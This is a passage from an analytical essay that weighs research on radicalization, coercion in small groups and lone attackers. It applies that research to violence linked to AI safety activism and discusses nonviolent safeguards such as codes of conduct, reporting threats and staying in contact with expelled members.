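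The evidence for all this is thin. It comes mostly from former members' memories, and there is much less statistical research on coercion in small groups than on terrorism.

Coercion does not reliably lead to attacks on outsiders, and attacks can happen without it. Leverage and Black Lotus attacked nobody, while the Earth Liberation Front burned buildings without any known coercion of its members. But in the United Red Army and Aum, beatings came before most of the murders, and members who had already hurt a friend had strong reasons to go along with later violence. A physical injury that a group hides or excuses is probably a much worse sign than long meetings or odd beliefs.

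### Assaulted, fragile and revolutionary groups

In the best-known attempt to explain why some millenarian groups kill, Wessinger divides the violent ones into three types. Mount Carmel on the day of the raid fits her "assaulted" type, and the aims of the Weather Underground and the United Red Army fit her "revolutionary" type.

The "fragile" type explains violence that makes little strategic sense. In this type, internal strain and outside pressure together threaten the group's highest goal. The group may attack its own members, outsiders or both, according to *Fragile millennial groups*.

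Aum fits this description in November 1989, when parents were complaining, a magazine was attacking the group and a lawyer was about to expose Asahara's false claims. It fits less well nine months earlier, when Aum killed Taguchi while facing little outside opposition. Its attempt to poison Tokyo in 1990 looks revolutionary. The United Red Army wanted a revolution but killed mostly its own members, as a fragile group might. If prosecutors are right about the first attack on Curtis Lind, the tenants who carried it out were also under strain, facing eviction and, in some cases, old criminal charges, though they would probably say they were the ones under assault.

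Wessinger's types are more useful for understanding violence after it has happened than for predicting it, because stress and opposition are common. In November 2025 Stop AI had members on trial, and a co-founder had allegedly assaulted a colleague in a quarrel over money. The group was fragile by Wessinger's definition, but its leaders called the police. When Leverage came under strain, most of its staff left.

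Coercion and violence may be more likely when members can neither give up their goal nor pursue it in another way. Stop AI could keep protesting without Kirchner, for example, while Asahara's role as savior depended on the world paying attention to him.

### Causes inside and outside the group

Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony, who studied new religious movements, divided the causes of violence into internal and external. The internal causes include apocalyptic beliefs, a charismatic leader and a way of life that covers everything a member does. The external causes include persecution and public hostility. John Hall, a critic of the Waco raid, focuses more on how the two interact. In his account, defectors, relatives, reporters and officials form a coalition against a group, and their actions can confirm its worst fears.

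David Bromley, another sociologist of religion, describes the conflict as a series of stages that can lead from mild tension to open hostility. At each stage, either side may adapt, withdraw or fight. Large-scale violence comes only at the last stage, when at least one side thinks it cannot survive alongside the other. Few conflicts get that far, so his account fits more easily with the many groups that quarrel with their neighbors but never hurt them.

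Aum is the strongest case for internal causes, since its members were beating and killing each other before the police paid attention to the group. At Waco, Koresh supplied the weapons and the prophecy, but the shooting started only when federal agents raided the compound. The United Red Army falls between these cases because police pressure drove its members into the mountains, but no outsider made them kill each other there.

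Bromley's stages fit part of the Zizians' history. LaSota's circle protested in 2019, sued after their arrest, lost, and then withdrew to the trucks in Vallejo. At least one of the four protesters left the group. The deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko fit the stages poorly, because the couple had no known part in the group's conflicts with rationalists, landlords or police.

In a newer theory, the external cause is political. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026) summarizes a report by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. He argues that AI is spreading faster than institutions can adapt, so people with grievances come to believe that the lawful ways of raising them are closed. He calls this the "tempo problem" and says that theorists of political violence regard that belief as the most consistent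 step between grievance and action.

The history of Earth First! gives limited support to the idea that losing faith in lawful means predicts violence. Dave Foreman decided in 1980 that lobbying had failed, and the movement he founded turned to sabotage. But its members are not known to have killed anyone, and many peaceful climate activists have lost faith in ordinary politics too. This loss of faith seems to precede illegal protest of all kinds, most of which does not harm people.

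### Radicalization and identity fusion

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate radical opinions from radical actions and rank each on its own pyramid. Near the bottom of the opinion pyramid are people who sympathize with a cause. Fewer people, higher up, think violence for it is justified, and the few at the top feel a personal duty to act. The action pyramid rises from doing nothing through lawful activism to terrorism. Someone can hold opinions near the top of the first pyramid for life without ever acting on them. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) estimates that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever commit radical violence.

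McCauley and Moskalenko have also listed about a dozen mechanisms that can move a person or group toward violence. One is the slippery slope, in which each act makes a slightly worse one easier. This is how the United Red Army went from extra rifle drill to fatal beatings, and how Aum went from hiding a death to killing someone. Another is love, since people often join a dangerous group because a friend or partner is in it. Isolation and danger bind a small group together and make its members depend heavily on one another's approval. Factions that compete for the same supporters may also try to outdo each other, as they did in Students for a Democratic Society in 1969.

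These mechanisms describe the violent cases well, but they also operate in groups that hurt nobody. Members of Leverage, for example, loved each other, became isolated and gradually went from treating demons as a metaphor to believing in them literally. There are a dozen mechanisms, so at least one will fit almost any case.

Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a person takes a threat to the group as a threat to themselves. In Wolfowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis of 127 studies, with 206 samples from 20 countries, fusion had the strongest link with radical intentions, meaning willingness to use violence for a cause. The correlation was 0.52, so fusion could account for about 27% of the differences between people in this willingness.

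Psychological traits and the factors behind ordinary crime had the strongest links with radicalization, while background facts such as age, income and education had the weakest. In one study that Wolfowicz and colleagues cite, 90% of Palestinian terrorists had full-time jobs, compared with 60% of the general population.

The meta-analysis measured each factor separately, though many of them overlap. A person who feels fused with a group is probably also committed to it and angry on its behalf. To see which factors matter when the others are taken into account, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, tested the twelve strongest together on 10,407 people in 40 countries. Identity fusion was not among the three that consistently held up:

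- moral neutralization, or reasoning that makes violence seem acceptable
- obsessive passion, a rigid attachment in which the cause controls the person
- perceived discrimination against one's group

The researchers also surveyed 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. The results again supported the first two factors, but the evidence for discrimination was weaker.

Moral neutralization resembles the one feature found only in the violent groups in the table, which makes the pattern more likely to be real. But the survey asked people what they would be willing to do, and almost none of them will ever do it. Outside the Muslim-majority countries and India, the participants supported governing parties and had little in common with a small movement that feels ignored. The survey was also conducted only once, so it cannot show whether people justify violence before or after they become willing to commit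 it.

Fusion may better explain why people stay. Emily Crotteau would not leave her colleagues at Leverage even though she expected things to get very bad, and members of the United Red Army came back to a camp where their friends were dying. Fusion explains lone actors poorly. Moreno-Gama, for example, posted only occasionally on PauseAI's server, which hardly suggests that he felt at one with the group.

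### Splits that produce deadlier groups

The best statistical work on splinter groups concerns armed rebels and terrorists. Perkoski (2015), in *Organizational Fragmentation and the Trajectory of Militant Splinter Groups*, took a random sample of 300 militant groups active since 1970 and recorded whether each began as a splinter and why. His main argument is that the reason for a split determines who leaves. If people leave because the old organization is too cautious, the new group will be full of people who want more violence. If they leave for several reasons, or for none in particular, the new group will have mixed views and be more likely to break up.

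The results below compare splinter groups with militant groups that formed in other ways, and account for differences such as ideology and country.

| Reason for the split | Deaths caused in the first year | Deaths caused per year over the group's life | Risk of ending in any given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | About 3 times as many | No clear difference | About 0.6 times |
| Ideology | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
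| Personal quarrels | About a third as many | A tenth to a fifth as many | No clear difference |
| Several reasons, or none in particular | About a third as many | A fifth to a third as many | About twice |

The true value of the first figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 8 times. In the long run, groups that split over strategy killed no more people per year than others, though their individual attacks tended to be deadlier. Splinter groups as a whole lasted about as long as other militant groups, so we can infer little from a group being a splinter without knowing why it split. Perkoski's later book, *Divided Not Conquered* (2022), develops the argument and again finds that groups formed around a single shared disagreement hold together better.

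These findings carry over only partly to small communities. Every group in the sample had killed at least one person, so the study cannot show what makes a peaceful group kill for the first time. The founders of a rebel splinter usually bring weapons and experience, and many of the splits over strategy happened because a parent organization was negotiating or had declared a ceasefire. Neither applied when PauseAI expelled two men for wanting to block doors.

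The idea about who leaves seems to apply more widely. The Earth Liberation Front, Just Stop Oil and Stop AI all grew out of disputes over tactics, and each was more confrontational than the movement it came from, though none of them killed anyone. The Zizians are an exception because they have been linked to killings despite splitting mainly over other issues. They quarrelled with CFAR and MIRI over discrimination, alleged misconduct, animals and personal grievances. In Perkoski's data, splits of this kind usually produce weak and less deadly groups.

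### Individual extremists and lone attackers

Other studies have compared individuals. *Correlates of Violent Political Extremism in the United States* (LaFree, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) compared violent extremists with nonviolent ones in a database of 1,473 American extremists. The violent ones were more likely to lack stable work and to have radical friends, a history of mental illness or a criminal record. Education, marriage and radical relatives made no clear difference. *When Extremists Become Violent* (Becker, 2019) used a larger version of the same database, with 1,757 people, and found that violence was associated with weaker ties to work and family and with more exposure to people who practiced or approved of violence.

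This database includes only people who were arrested, indicted or killed, or who belonged to an organization with serious legal trouble. The studies therefore compare violent extremists with tax protesters and vandals. They leave out people who have worried about AI for ten years and broken no laws, so the factors that distinguish bombers from vandals may not show which people with such worries will become violent.

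Lone attackers are the most relevant to recent events. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 people in several countries who had carried out or planned attacks alone, and found no common profile. Many were socially isolated, but many had regular contact with a wider movement, and few acted on impulse. In 79% of cases, other people knew of the attacker's extreme views. In 64%, friends or family knew that the person intended to commit violence, and in 58%, somebody knew details of the preparations.

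A 2016 study by RUSI, a British security institute, found a lower figure. In its sample, 46% of lone attackers had revealed their views or plans to someone, giving that person a chance to notice the danger. Religious attackers told friends and family much more often than right-wing attackers did. Such studies have to rely on court records and news reports, which may leave out what people knew but never admitted.

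*Scattered Attacks* argues that most lone actors are not very isolated. Many have personal ties to radical networks, and their attacks tend to come in clusters. Snyder, who had a marriage license with Youngblut, may be an example, if he is guilty. Moreno-Gama's known ties to activists were much weaker. Gill's research summary, *Lone-actor terrorism*, adds that these attackers look and behave a lot like mass murderers who aren't acting for a cause, and that ideology is only part of their motivation. The last point fits Kaczynski, who wrote about revenge years before he published his theory.

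### Why prediction is weak

Almost all of the usual warning signs are common among people who will never hurt anyone. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone attackers with 2,108 ordinary people in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. The attackers were more often unemployed and more often had criminal convictions, diagnosed mental disorders and a recent crisis. But the ordinary people more often reported chronic stress, money problems, bad relationships and being ignored by someone important to them. About 13% of the ordinary people expressed support for using violence to achieve their goals, and 23% knew someone with an extremist ideology.

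Part of the gap arises because the ordinary people filled in a questionnaire, while the facts about attackers came from public records, which don't cover troubles such as a friend breaking a promise. The comparison still shows that studying attackers alone is misleading, because their troubles can look alarming even when many other people have had the same ones.

The rarity of dangerous people makes the problem much worse, as it would in screening hostile comments about AI. Suppose five people in a community of 20,000 are dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 90% of them and only 5% of everyone else. The sign would flag about 1,000 people, of whom only four or five, fewer than one in 200, would be dangerous. For even half of those flagged to be dangerous, the sign could appear in no more than about one in 4,400 of the others, and no known sign comes close to that.

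Published tests of threat assessment tools can hide this difficulty. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes a test of the TRAP-18, a checklist for judging whether someone may attack, on 58 American anti-government extremists. The checklist correctly classified 76% of them as violent or nonviolent. But 30 of the 58 were violent, so calling them all violent would have been right 52% of the time. If the tool were equally accurate in the invented community, it would flag about 4,800 people, including four of the five violent members. It makes more sense to use the tool on people who have already caused concern, as its designers intended.

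Research on groups has the same weakness. Suppose that eight of ten violent groups had members who lived together. If 800 of 1,000 peaceful groups also did, shared housing would not predict violence. If only 80 did, a group with shared housing would be about 40 times as likely to be violent as one without. Nobody has counted the peaceful groups, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The eleven groups in the table cannot settle the question, because most of them are famous for having gone wrong.

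Some terrorism researchers have started to study people and groups that held back from violence. *Restraint in Terrorist Groups and Radical Milieus*, a 2020 issue of Perspectives on Terrorism, is devoted to the subject. According to one of its articles, the most common outcome of radicalization is staying out of terrorist violence.

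## Norms and institutions that could lower the risk in AI safety communities

No known warning sign identifies the few dangerous people in a community, so AI safety groups have to rely on rules that apply to everyone and on responding well when somebody does something alarming. Several groups already do both. Researchers do not appear to have tested these safeguards in an AI safety community, and the evidence for them comes from other movements, interviews and a few recent cases.

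### Rules against violence

PauseAI tells its volunteers to sign an agreement, and PauseAI US says its version commits them to nonviolence and obeying the law. Unlike the Earth Liberation Front, PauseAI counts damage to property as violence. Under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, people who join a protest also promise to avoid verbal aggression. PauseAI US checks protesters' signs and rejects any that might suggest violence, for example by showing blood.

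These rules have drawbacks. PauseAI lost two committed organizers over them and gives up sit-ins and blockades, which many peaceful movements have used. The rules also depend on people meaning what they sign. Kirchner had publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and his friends believed him, until he allegedly hit a colleague and said he no longer thought it was working.

The best guide to when such rules hold is research on movements that were much more violent. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2018), in *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, studied British jihadists, the British extreme right of the 1990s and British animal liberationists. They collected the ways in which members held each other back, which they call "internal brakes", and sorted them by the reasoning behind them:

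- strategic: violence will fail, bring arrests or drive away supporters
- moral: violence is wrong, or wrong against these particular people
- identity: violence is not the sort of thing the group does
- views of outsiders: opponents differ from one another, and some could become allies
- organizational: the group has built its work around other tactics and has no weapons or training

PauseAI uses most of these measures. Its protest code gives a strategic reason, that violence would quickly undermine the cause. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* gives a moral one, rejecting personal attacks because they are unethical and not because they would be unhelpful. The moral reason is likely to last longer, since a member who comes to believe an attack would work no longer has a strategic reason to hold back. PauseAI's chief executive and many of its staff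 and volunteers are engineers, some of whom spent years in the AI industry. People with former colleagues at a company are probably less likely to see everyone there as an enemy.

Many groups have weaker rules than this. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021), in *How the "Internal Brakes" on Violent Escalation Work and Fail*, found that leaders often accept violence in principle, for instance as a last resort, and then argue that the time for it has not come. This helps keep impatient members in the group, but when circumstances change, those members can argue that the time has come. Al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist group, had long avoided direct involvement in terrorism, partly so it could keep preaching freely. It abandoned that caution after the Islamic State declared a caliphate. A "last resort" rule would be particularly risky among people who expect AI to escape human control within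 a few years, because a powerful new model or a failed bill could persuade one of them that the time had come.

Busher and colleagues found published rules everywhere but few visible cases of enforcement, though some groups may enforce their rules in private. After animal liberationists set fire to a pub and put people's lives at risk, a supporters' group that usually gave money to activists facing trial refused to help the arsonists. No similar attack followed, but a single case is not enough to show that the refusal was the reason. Busher and colleagues expect organizational brakes to be weakest in movements without leaders. This is a problem for the rationalist community because nobody can expel a person from it, and each funder, event organizer or group house can withhold only its own money, invitations or rooms.

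Enforcement is easier on a forum. PauseAI's moderators flagged one of Moreno-Gama's 34 messages as ambiguous and warned him, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). They banned him after the attack, and Discord later did the same, as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026) reported. A moderator began deleting his messages, the normal procedure after a ban, but stopped when the group realized that investigators might need them. Saving a copy before deleting any messages would be an easy improvement.

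After Moreno-Gama asked on Stop AI's forum about talking about violence and got a firm answer, a moderator could also have written to him privately to ask what was on his mind. Most people who ask such questions are probably curious or joking, so writing to each of them would take a lot of volunteers' time and lead to only a few useful conversations.

Groups can also condemn an attack publicly. On the day of the attack on Sam Altman's home, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, called it "utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026). Organizations have reasons to say this whether or not they mean it, but Busher and colleagues found that criticism from inside a movement can affect what happens after an unusually violent act. When bombs went off in Bristol in 1989 and 1990, many readers of animal liberation magazines wrote in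 to express their disgust. Activists went on setting fires, but none used that kind of bomb again.

The letters may not have been the cause, since bombings also bring a heavy police response. If they helped, it was probably because the bombers wanted the good opinion of the ordinary activists who wrote them. A potential attacker may care less about an institute's press statement than about what people say in the channel he uses every evening. People's reasons for objecting to violence also matter. After David Copeland set off nail bombs in London in 1999, some figures on the extreme right objected only that the time was not right for armed struggle, which implied that a better time might come.

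### Warnings and reports

Stop AI's decision to report Kirchner is the clearest example of an AI safety group acting on a warning. The alleged assault took place on a Sunday. Members say they called the police the next day but that nothing came of it. Kirchner apologized, and the group handled the matter privately for several days because it did not think he was an immediate danger. Then he missed a court hearing, and on Friday his colleagues found his home unlocked and empty. They called the police again, warned the AI companies and published a statement naming him.

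City Journal blames the movement for giving Kirchner's violent thoughts a moral rationale, but it credited Stop AI with going to the police. The episode was hard on the group. Matthew Hall, the colleague Kirchner had allegedly hit, spent two and a half weeks searching for him, afraid that he would hurt somebody or himself, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. Members also said that the subpoena for Altman lapsed because Kirchner was not in court. The case shows that a first call to the police may achieve nothing and that someone has to keep checking. Although no attack followed, the case cannot show that reporting works, because nobody knows whether Kirchner would have carried one out.

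Some activist groups have rules that could discourage such calls. Under Extinction Rebellion UK's *Rebel Agreement*, members do not talk to the police unless they have had training, and they protect each other's identities. These rules are sensible for people who expect to be arrested for sitting in a road, but a member frightened by a friend's behavior might take them as a reason to keep quiet, so such an agreement needs an exception for threats to life. PauseAI's protesters, by contrast, promise to report threatening behavior to the organizers or the police immediately.

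Police forces, schools and large employers handle such reports through threat assessment. Assessors start with a person who has already worried somebody and ask whether that person has chosen a target, looked for weapons, told anyone about a plan or recently suffered a serious loss. They then try to reduce the danger, which can mean finding the person treatment or a place to live as well as calling the police. The method suits a small community because friends or relatives of lone attackers have often known something beforehand. But tests of assessors' checklists have been small, and none of the known ones involved AI activists. A volunteer group would do better to find a trained assessor in advance than to attempt the work itself.

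The main danger of encouraging reports is that people will accuse harmless eccentrics. The rationalist community has many members with strange theories, clothes and sleeping habits, and very few of them will ever hurt anyone. False alarms can be dangerous too, as the police response to the 2019 protest against CFAR showed. Reports should therefore be about conduct, such as assaulting someone, threatening a particular person or keeping a list of executives' home addresses. Saying there is a 90% chance of extinction or wearing a black cape is not a reason to report someone.

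PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* tries to protect both the person who reports a concern and the person accused. Members may not retaliate against someone who reports in good faith, even if the report is unfounded, but knowingly making a false report breaks the rules. While the group looks into a concern, it can keep two people apart or suspend someone temporarily, and neither step counts as a finding of guilt. These temporary measures make it easier to speak up early, because a member can raise a concern without ending someone's membership. PauseAI has not published any record of how often it has used the procedure.

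### Complaint bodies and their conflicts of interest

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that runs the movement's main conferences, has a community health team that deals with complaints and interpersonal conflicts. According to its *What does “community health” mean?*, the team is not a human resources department and does not decide who may attend the conferences, though it often gives its opinion. It has sometimes helped groups pay for a mediator or a lawyer. In a discussion of *Closing notes on Nonlinear investigation*, a post about how a small nonprofit had treated its staff, a manager agreed that the team was not "the EA police" but denied that it rarely acted on what people told it.

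Its most public difficulty came in 2023, when the center was part of two linked charities called Effective Ventures, one British and one American. According to *Community Health & Special Projects*, the charities hired outside investigators to look into reports of sexual misconduct by a man who had been a trustee of the British charity, and into how the team had responded to those reports. The team had therefore been handling complaints about someone who helped govern its own employer.

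The *Charity Inquiry* by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, later described the British trustees' investigation of a historic safeguarding incident. The investigation found no wider pattern of such incidents in the charity, but concluded that its complaints procedures could be clearer. The trustees then updated their policies.

People who want to keep a complaint from one member of the community health team can send it to another, and the team can then handle it without involving the first. This helps when the problem is a personal friendship, but not when the complaint is about the team's employer. *Two things that I think could make the community better* proposes making the team a separate organization, and other effective altruists have suggested that its leaders should hold no posts with funders. Independence would make the team easier to trust, but it could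 also reduce the team's influence over conference admissions. The team would also still need funding, and its most likely donors belong to the same movement and might one day be the subject of a complaint.

Formal procedures might have helped CFAR act sooner on LaSota and Brent Dill by sending scattered concerns to one person. Five separate complaints about the same person are much stronger evidence of a problem than a single odd remark. CFAR still could not have investigated what happened in private houses, where much of the community's life takes place.

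A complaint body is most useful when the person causing harm is also in charge, as at Black Lotus. PauseAI's protocol requires a way to report senior leaders to someone outside the organization, but the published version still lists that contact as "to be confirmed".

These bodies are all hard to judge by results, because their failures become public while their successes stay confidential or consist of things that never happened. They could at least publish, without naming anyone, how many complaints they receive each year, how long they take to answer and what action they take.

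### Protection against coercion

Rules against violence do little for people whom a group controls through exhaustion or dependence. Brennan's essay on rationalist groups ends with advice for them. The simplest is to keep work, housing and therapy separate, so that losing one does not mean losing the others. Brennan also advises having several groups of friends, including some who are not rationalists. Members should check the argument, or ask someone they did not meet through their house, before believing something because everyone in the house believes it.

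Brennan treats constant discussion of psychology and group dynamics as a warning sign. It becomes serious if the talks last many hours and crowd out the rest of a person's life, are mostly about the members' own feelings, or are tense and unpleasant. As a remedy, Brennan suggests doing things that visibly succeed or fail and testing beliefs against reality.

Brennan also recommends trusting an argument less the longer and more abstract it is. If an argument has ten steps, each 90% likely to be right if the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 35% chance of being right. Many rationalists would object that early warnings about AI also rested on long abstract arguments, and Brennan gives the community credit for those warnings. The advice is easiest to defend where Brennan applies it most strictly, to arguments that hurting people is acceptable or that nothing else matters. Someone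 who acts on a doubtful argument by writing a paper does little harm if the argument is wrong.

All this advice is based on interviews with people from a few groups. It is plausible, and some of it resembles the changes Leverage made after its first version broke up, but no one has checked whether people who follow it fare better. Following it also costs money, because many people share houses with colleagues to save on high Bay Area rents. Shared housing can also be good for residents, as it was at Benton House.

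The people who most need the advice to be careful about joining a demanding group "if you have nowhere else to go" are also the ones who find it hardest to follow. Money would help them more. A fund could give 20 people a year $6,000 each, enough for a room elsewhere for a few months, at a cost of $120,000 a year. It would have to be independent of any employer or landlord in the community, and it should not require applicants to denounce the group they are leaving. Shelters for victims of domestic abuse work on a similar principle, but this is only an analogy.

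For the community as a whole, Brennan also suggests that experienced members be honest with newcomers about how likely they are to get a job in AI safety, and not treat people without one as if their lives were pointless. Mike Blume, the former resident of Benton House, now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. Brennan says this path is common, and it lets people contribute to the cause without depending on a small group for an income. Honesty about job prospects may, however, discourage a few people who would have done well.

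One of Brennan's interviewees thought that early rationalists helped struggling newcomers become independent, then "pulled the ladder up behind them" once they were doing well themselves. Brennan is not sure this is true, since the community still supports many people and has always failed others. Brennan also suggests talking more about ethical injunctions, such as the rule against murder.

### The dilemma of expulsion

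Expelling a dangerous member protects everyone else and shows that a group enforces its rules, but it may also cut that person off from the last people who could talk them out of doing harm. Busher and colleagues describe a case in which this seems to have happened. In the early 1990s the far-right British National Party set up a group of street fighters called Combat 18 to protect its meetings. After winning a council seat in 1993, the party banned the group because it wanted to look respectable. Combat 18 became more violent, partly because the party's moderates had lost their influence over it. Its members later turned on each other, and one of them was murdered.

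Combat 18 was violent before the ban, and it might have grown worse anyway. The party had good reason to act, since it could not have won many voters while its stewards were beating people up. The case suggests that expelling a whole faction is riskier than expelling one person, because the members of a faction can go on encouraging each other. The exclusions of LaSota and Kirchner differed in this way, since several friends who shared LaSota's grievances stayed with her after CFAR stopped inviting her to events, while nobody is known to have followed Kirchner.

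The two also differed in how much contact they kept. A rationalist published a warning about LaSota's circle, and over the following years several members stopped speaking to old friends. Kirchner's colleagues met him on the day of the alleged assault, when he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They were still in touch with him the evening before he disappeared, so they noticed quickly. Their public statement told him that they cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not done anything he could not come back from. This did not bring him back, so the case does not prove that contact works, but staying in touch did give other people an early warning.

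One critic thought the statement sounded too welcoming and insisted that Kirchner never work on AI issues again. Someone could agree that he should have no further role in the movement and still want his friends to answer if he calls.

Research on how people leave extremist groups gives this some support. Busher and colleagues cite Tore Bjørgo, a Norwegian researcher who studied young people in racist groups. When members lose their outside ties, the group's ideas influence them more and they have obligations to fewer people. In Zwerman and Steinhoff's study of underground groups, supporters who stood by activists after their arrest helped them give up violence.

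People can also have doubts for a long time before they leave. In 1989 a far-right activist took part in an attack on a meeting at a library in south London that put 17 people in the hospital. Most of those at the meeting were women, and he was ashamed of the attack. He stayed in the movement and kept fighting, sometimes with pleasure, but avoided attacks of that kind. He eventually left and helped the anti-fascists he had fought. Someone in his position needs people outside the group who will listen before he has fully made up his mind.

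Busher and colleagues add that people find it easier to back away from violence if they can do so without humiliation. They point to programs against gang violence in American cities that have had success by giving young men a way out that protects their reputation. For an activist, the way out might be a friend telling him that the cause needs him out of prison. These programs and studies dealt with people in violent groups, many of whom had already committed crimes, so their lessons apply to an expelled AI activist only by analogy.

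Staying in touch with someone after expelling him would need clear limits. He would lose access to money, keys, mailing lists and events. One or two people who get along with him, and whom he has not hurt, would call or meet him regularly. Brennan advises friends of people in troubled groups to have normal conversations with them and not to make them defend the group, which seems right here too. The friends could also help with practical matters such as finding a room or a doctor. They should tell him at the start that they will go to the police if he threatens anyone, so that he doesn't feel betrayed if they do.

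This arrangement is demanding for the friends and may put them in danger, so they should be free to stop. Victims may feel that the group is siding with the person who hurt them, so they should know about the arrangement and have their own support. The arrangement also works only if the person wants it. Ophelia Bauckholt's friends did not push her away, but they say she stopped speaking to them.

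For less serious conduct, a group can often avoid the dilemma. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* allows responses to a violation that range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban, with a formal warning, an agreement about future behavior and a temporary suspension in between.

### Lawful outlets and open discussion

People who believe that everyone may soon die want to do something about it. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging them to hold back. It offers them ordinary political work, and encourages local organizers to arrange meetings with congressional offices. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a conference in June 2025 that trained about 60 volunteers, after which the German chapter organized a petition signed by 150 professors.

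Some activists find this too mild. Michael Trazzi, who had been frustrated by a short PauseAI protest, went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He told Transformer that activists put pressure on a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying". A hunger strike is legal and threatens nobody else, and it can satisfy a wish for sacrifice that a petition cannot. But it can seriously damage the striker's health.

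The history of animal liberation suggests that outlets matter, and also shows how they can fail. In the early 1980s, British activists believed that the public was on their side, and some of them replaced secret raids on laboratories with mass invasions in daylight, which caused much less damage. The invasions were still illegal, and after many arrests and heavy sentences, the activists decided that the punishment was too great and the movement went back to secret raids. People apparently keep using a more open method only if they believe that it is working and that they can bear the consequences. PauseAI tells its members that a pause is "entirely achievable", which may keep them hopeful for now but could make the disappointment worse if no pause comes.

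An outlet also has to reach the people who need it. Moreno-Gama was on PauseAI's server for about two years but attended no events and took part in no campaigns. Inviting quiet forum members to a local meeting would take little effort and might put some of them in contact with people who would notice a change in them, though nobody has tested this.

One objection to many of these safeguards is that they police what people say about the danger. Protesters who join PauseAI promise, under the heading "Action over doom", to focus on "actionable solutions". After Kirchner's disappearance, Hall wanted Stop AI to sound more hopeful. If the risk is very high, such rules could push people to understate it. They could also leave the most frightened members feeling that they can be honest only somewhere else.

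Groups can reduce this problem by regulating members' conduct rather than their estimates of the risk. For example, a rule about what protesters write on signs need not apply to an informal discussion of the odds of catastrophe. It is harder to decide whether members may discuss the ethics of violence. If a forum bans the subject, members who are starting to find the case for violence convincing won't hear the counterarguments there. If it allows the subject, the discussion may spread that case and frighten the potential targets.

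The magazine Arkangel offers some evidence for allowing debate. Some of the more radical British animal liberationists founded it to unite their movement, but moderates repeatedly used it to criticize violent tactics. Busher and colleagues think that such shared spaces can restrain radicals by showing them how many of their allies disagree. A forum could follow this example by allowing general arguments and making sure someone answers them, while removing threats and anything that names a target. Busher and colleagues also warn that frequent arguments against violence are hard to interpret, because they may mean either that a movement's limits are firm or that it is about to split.
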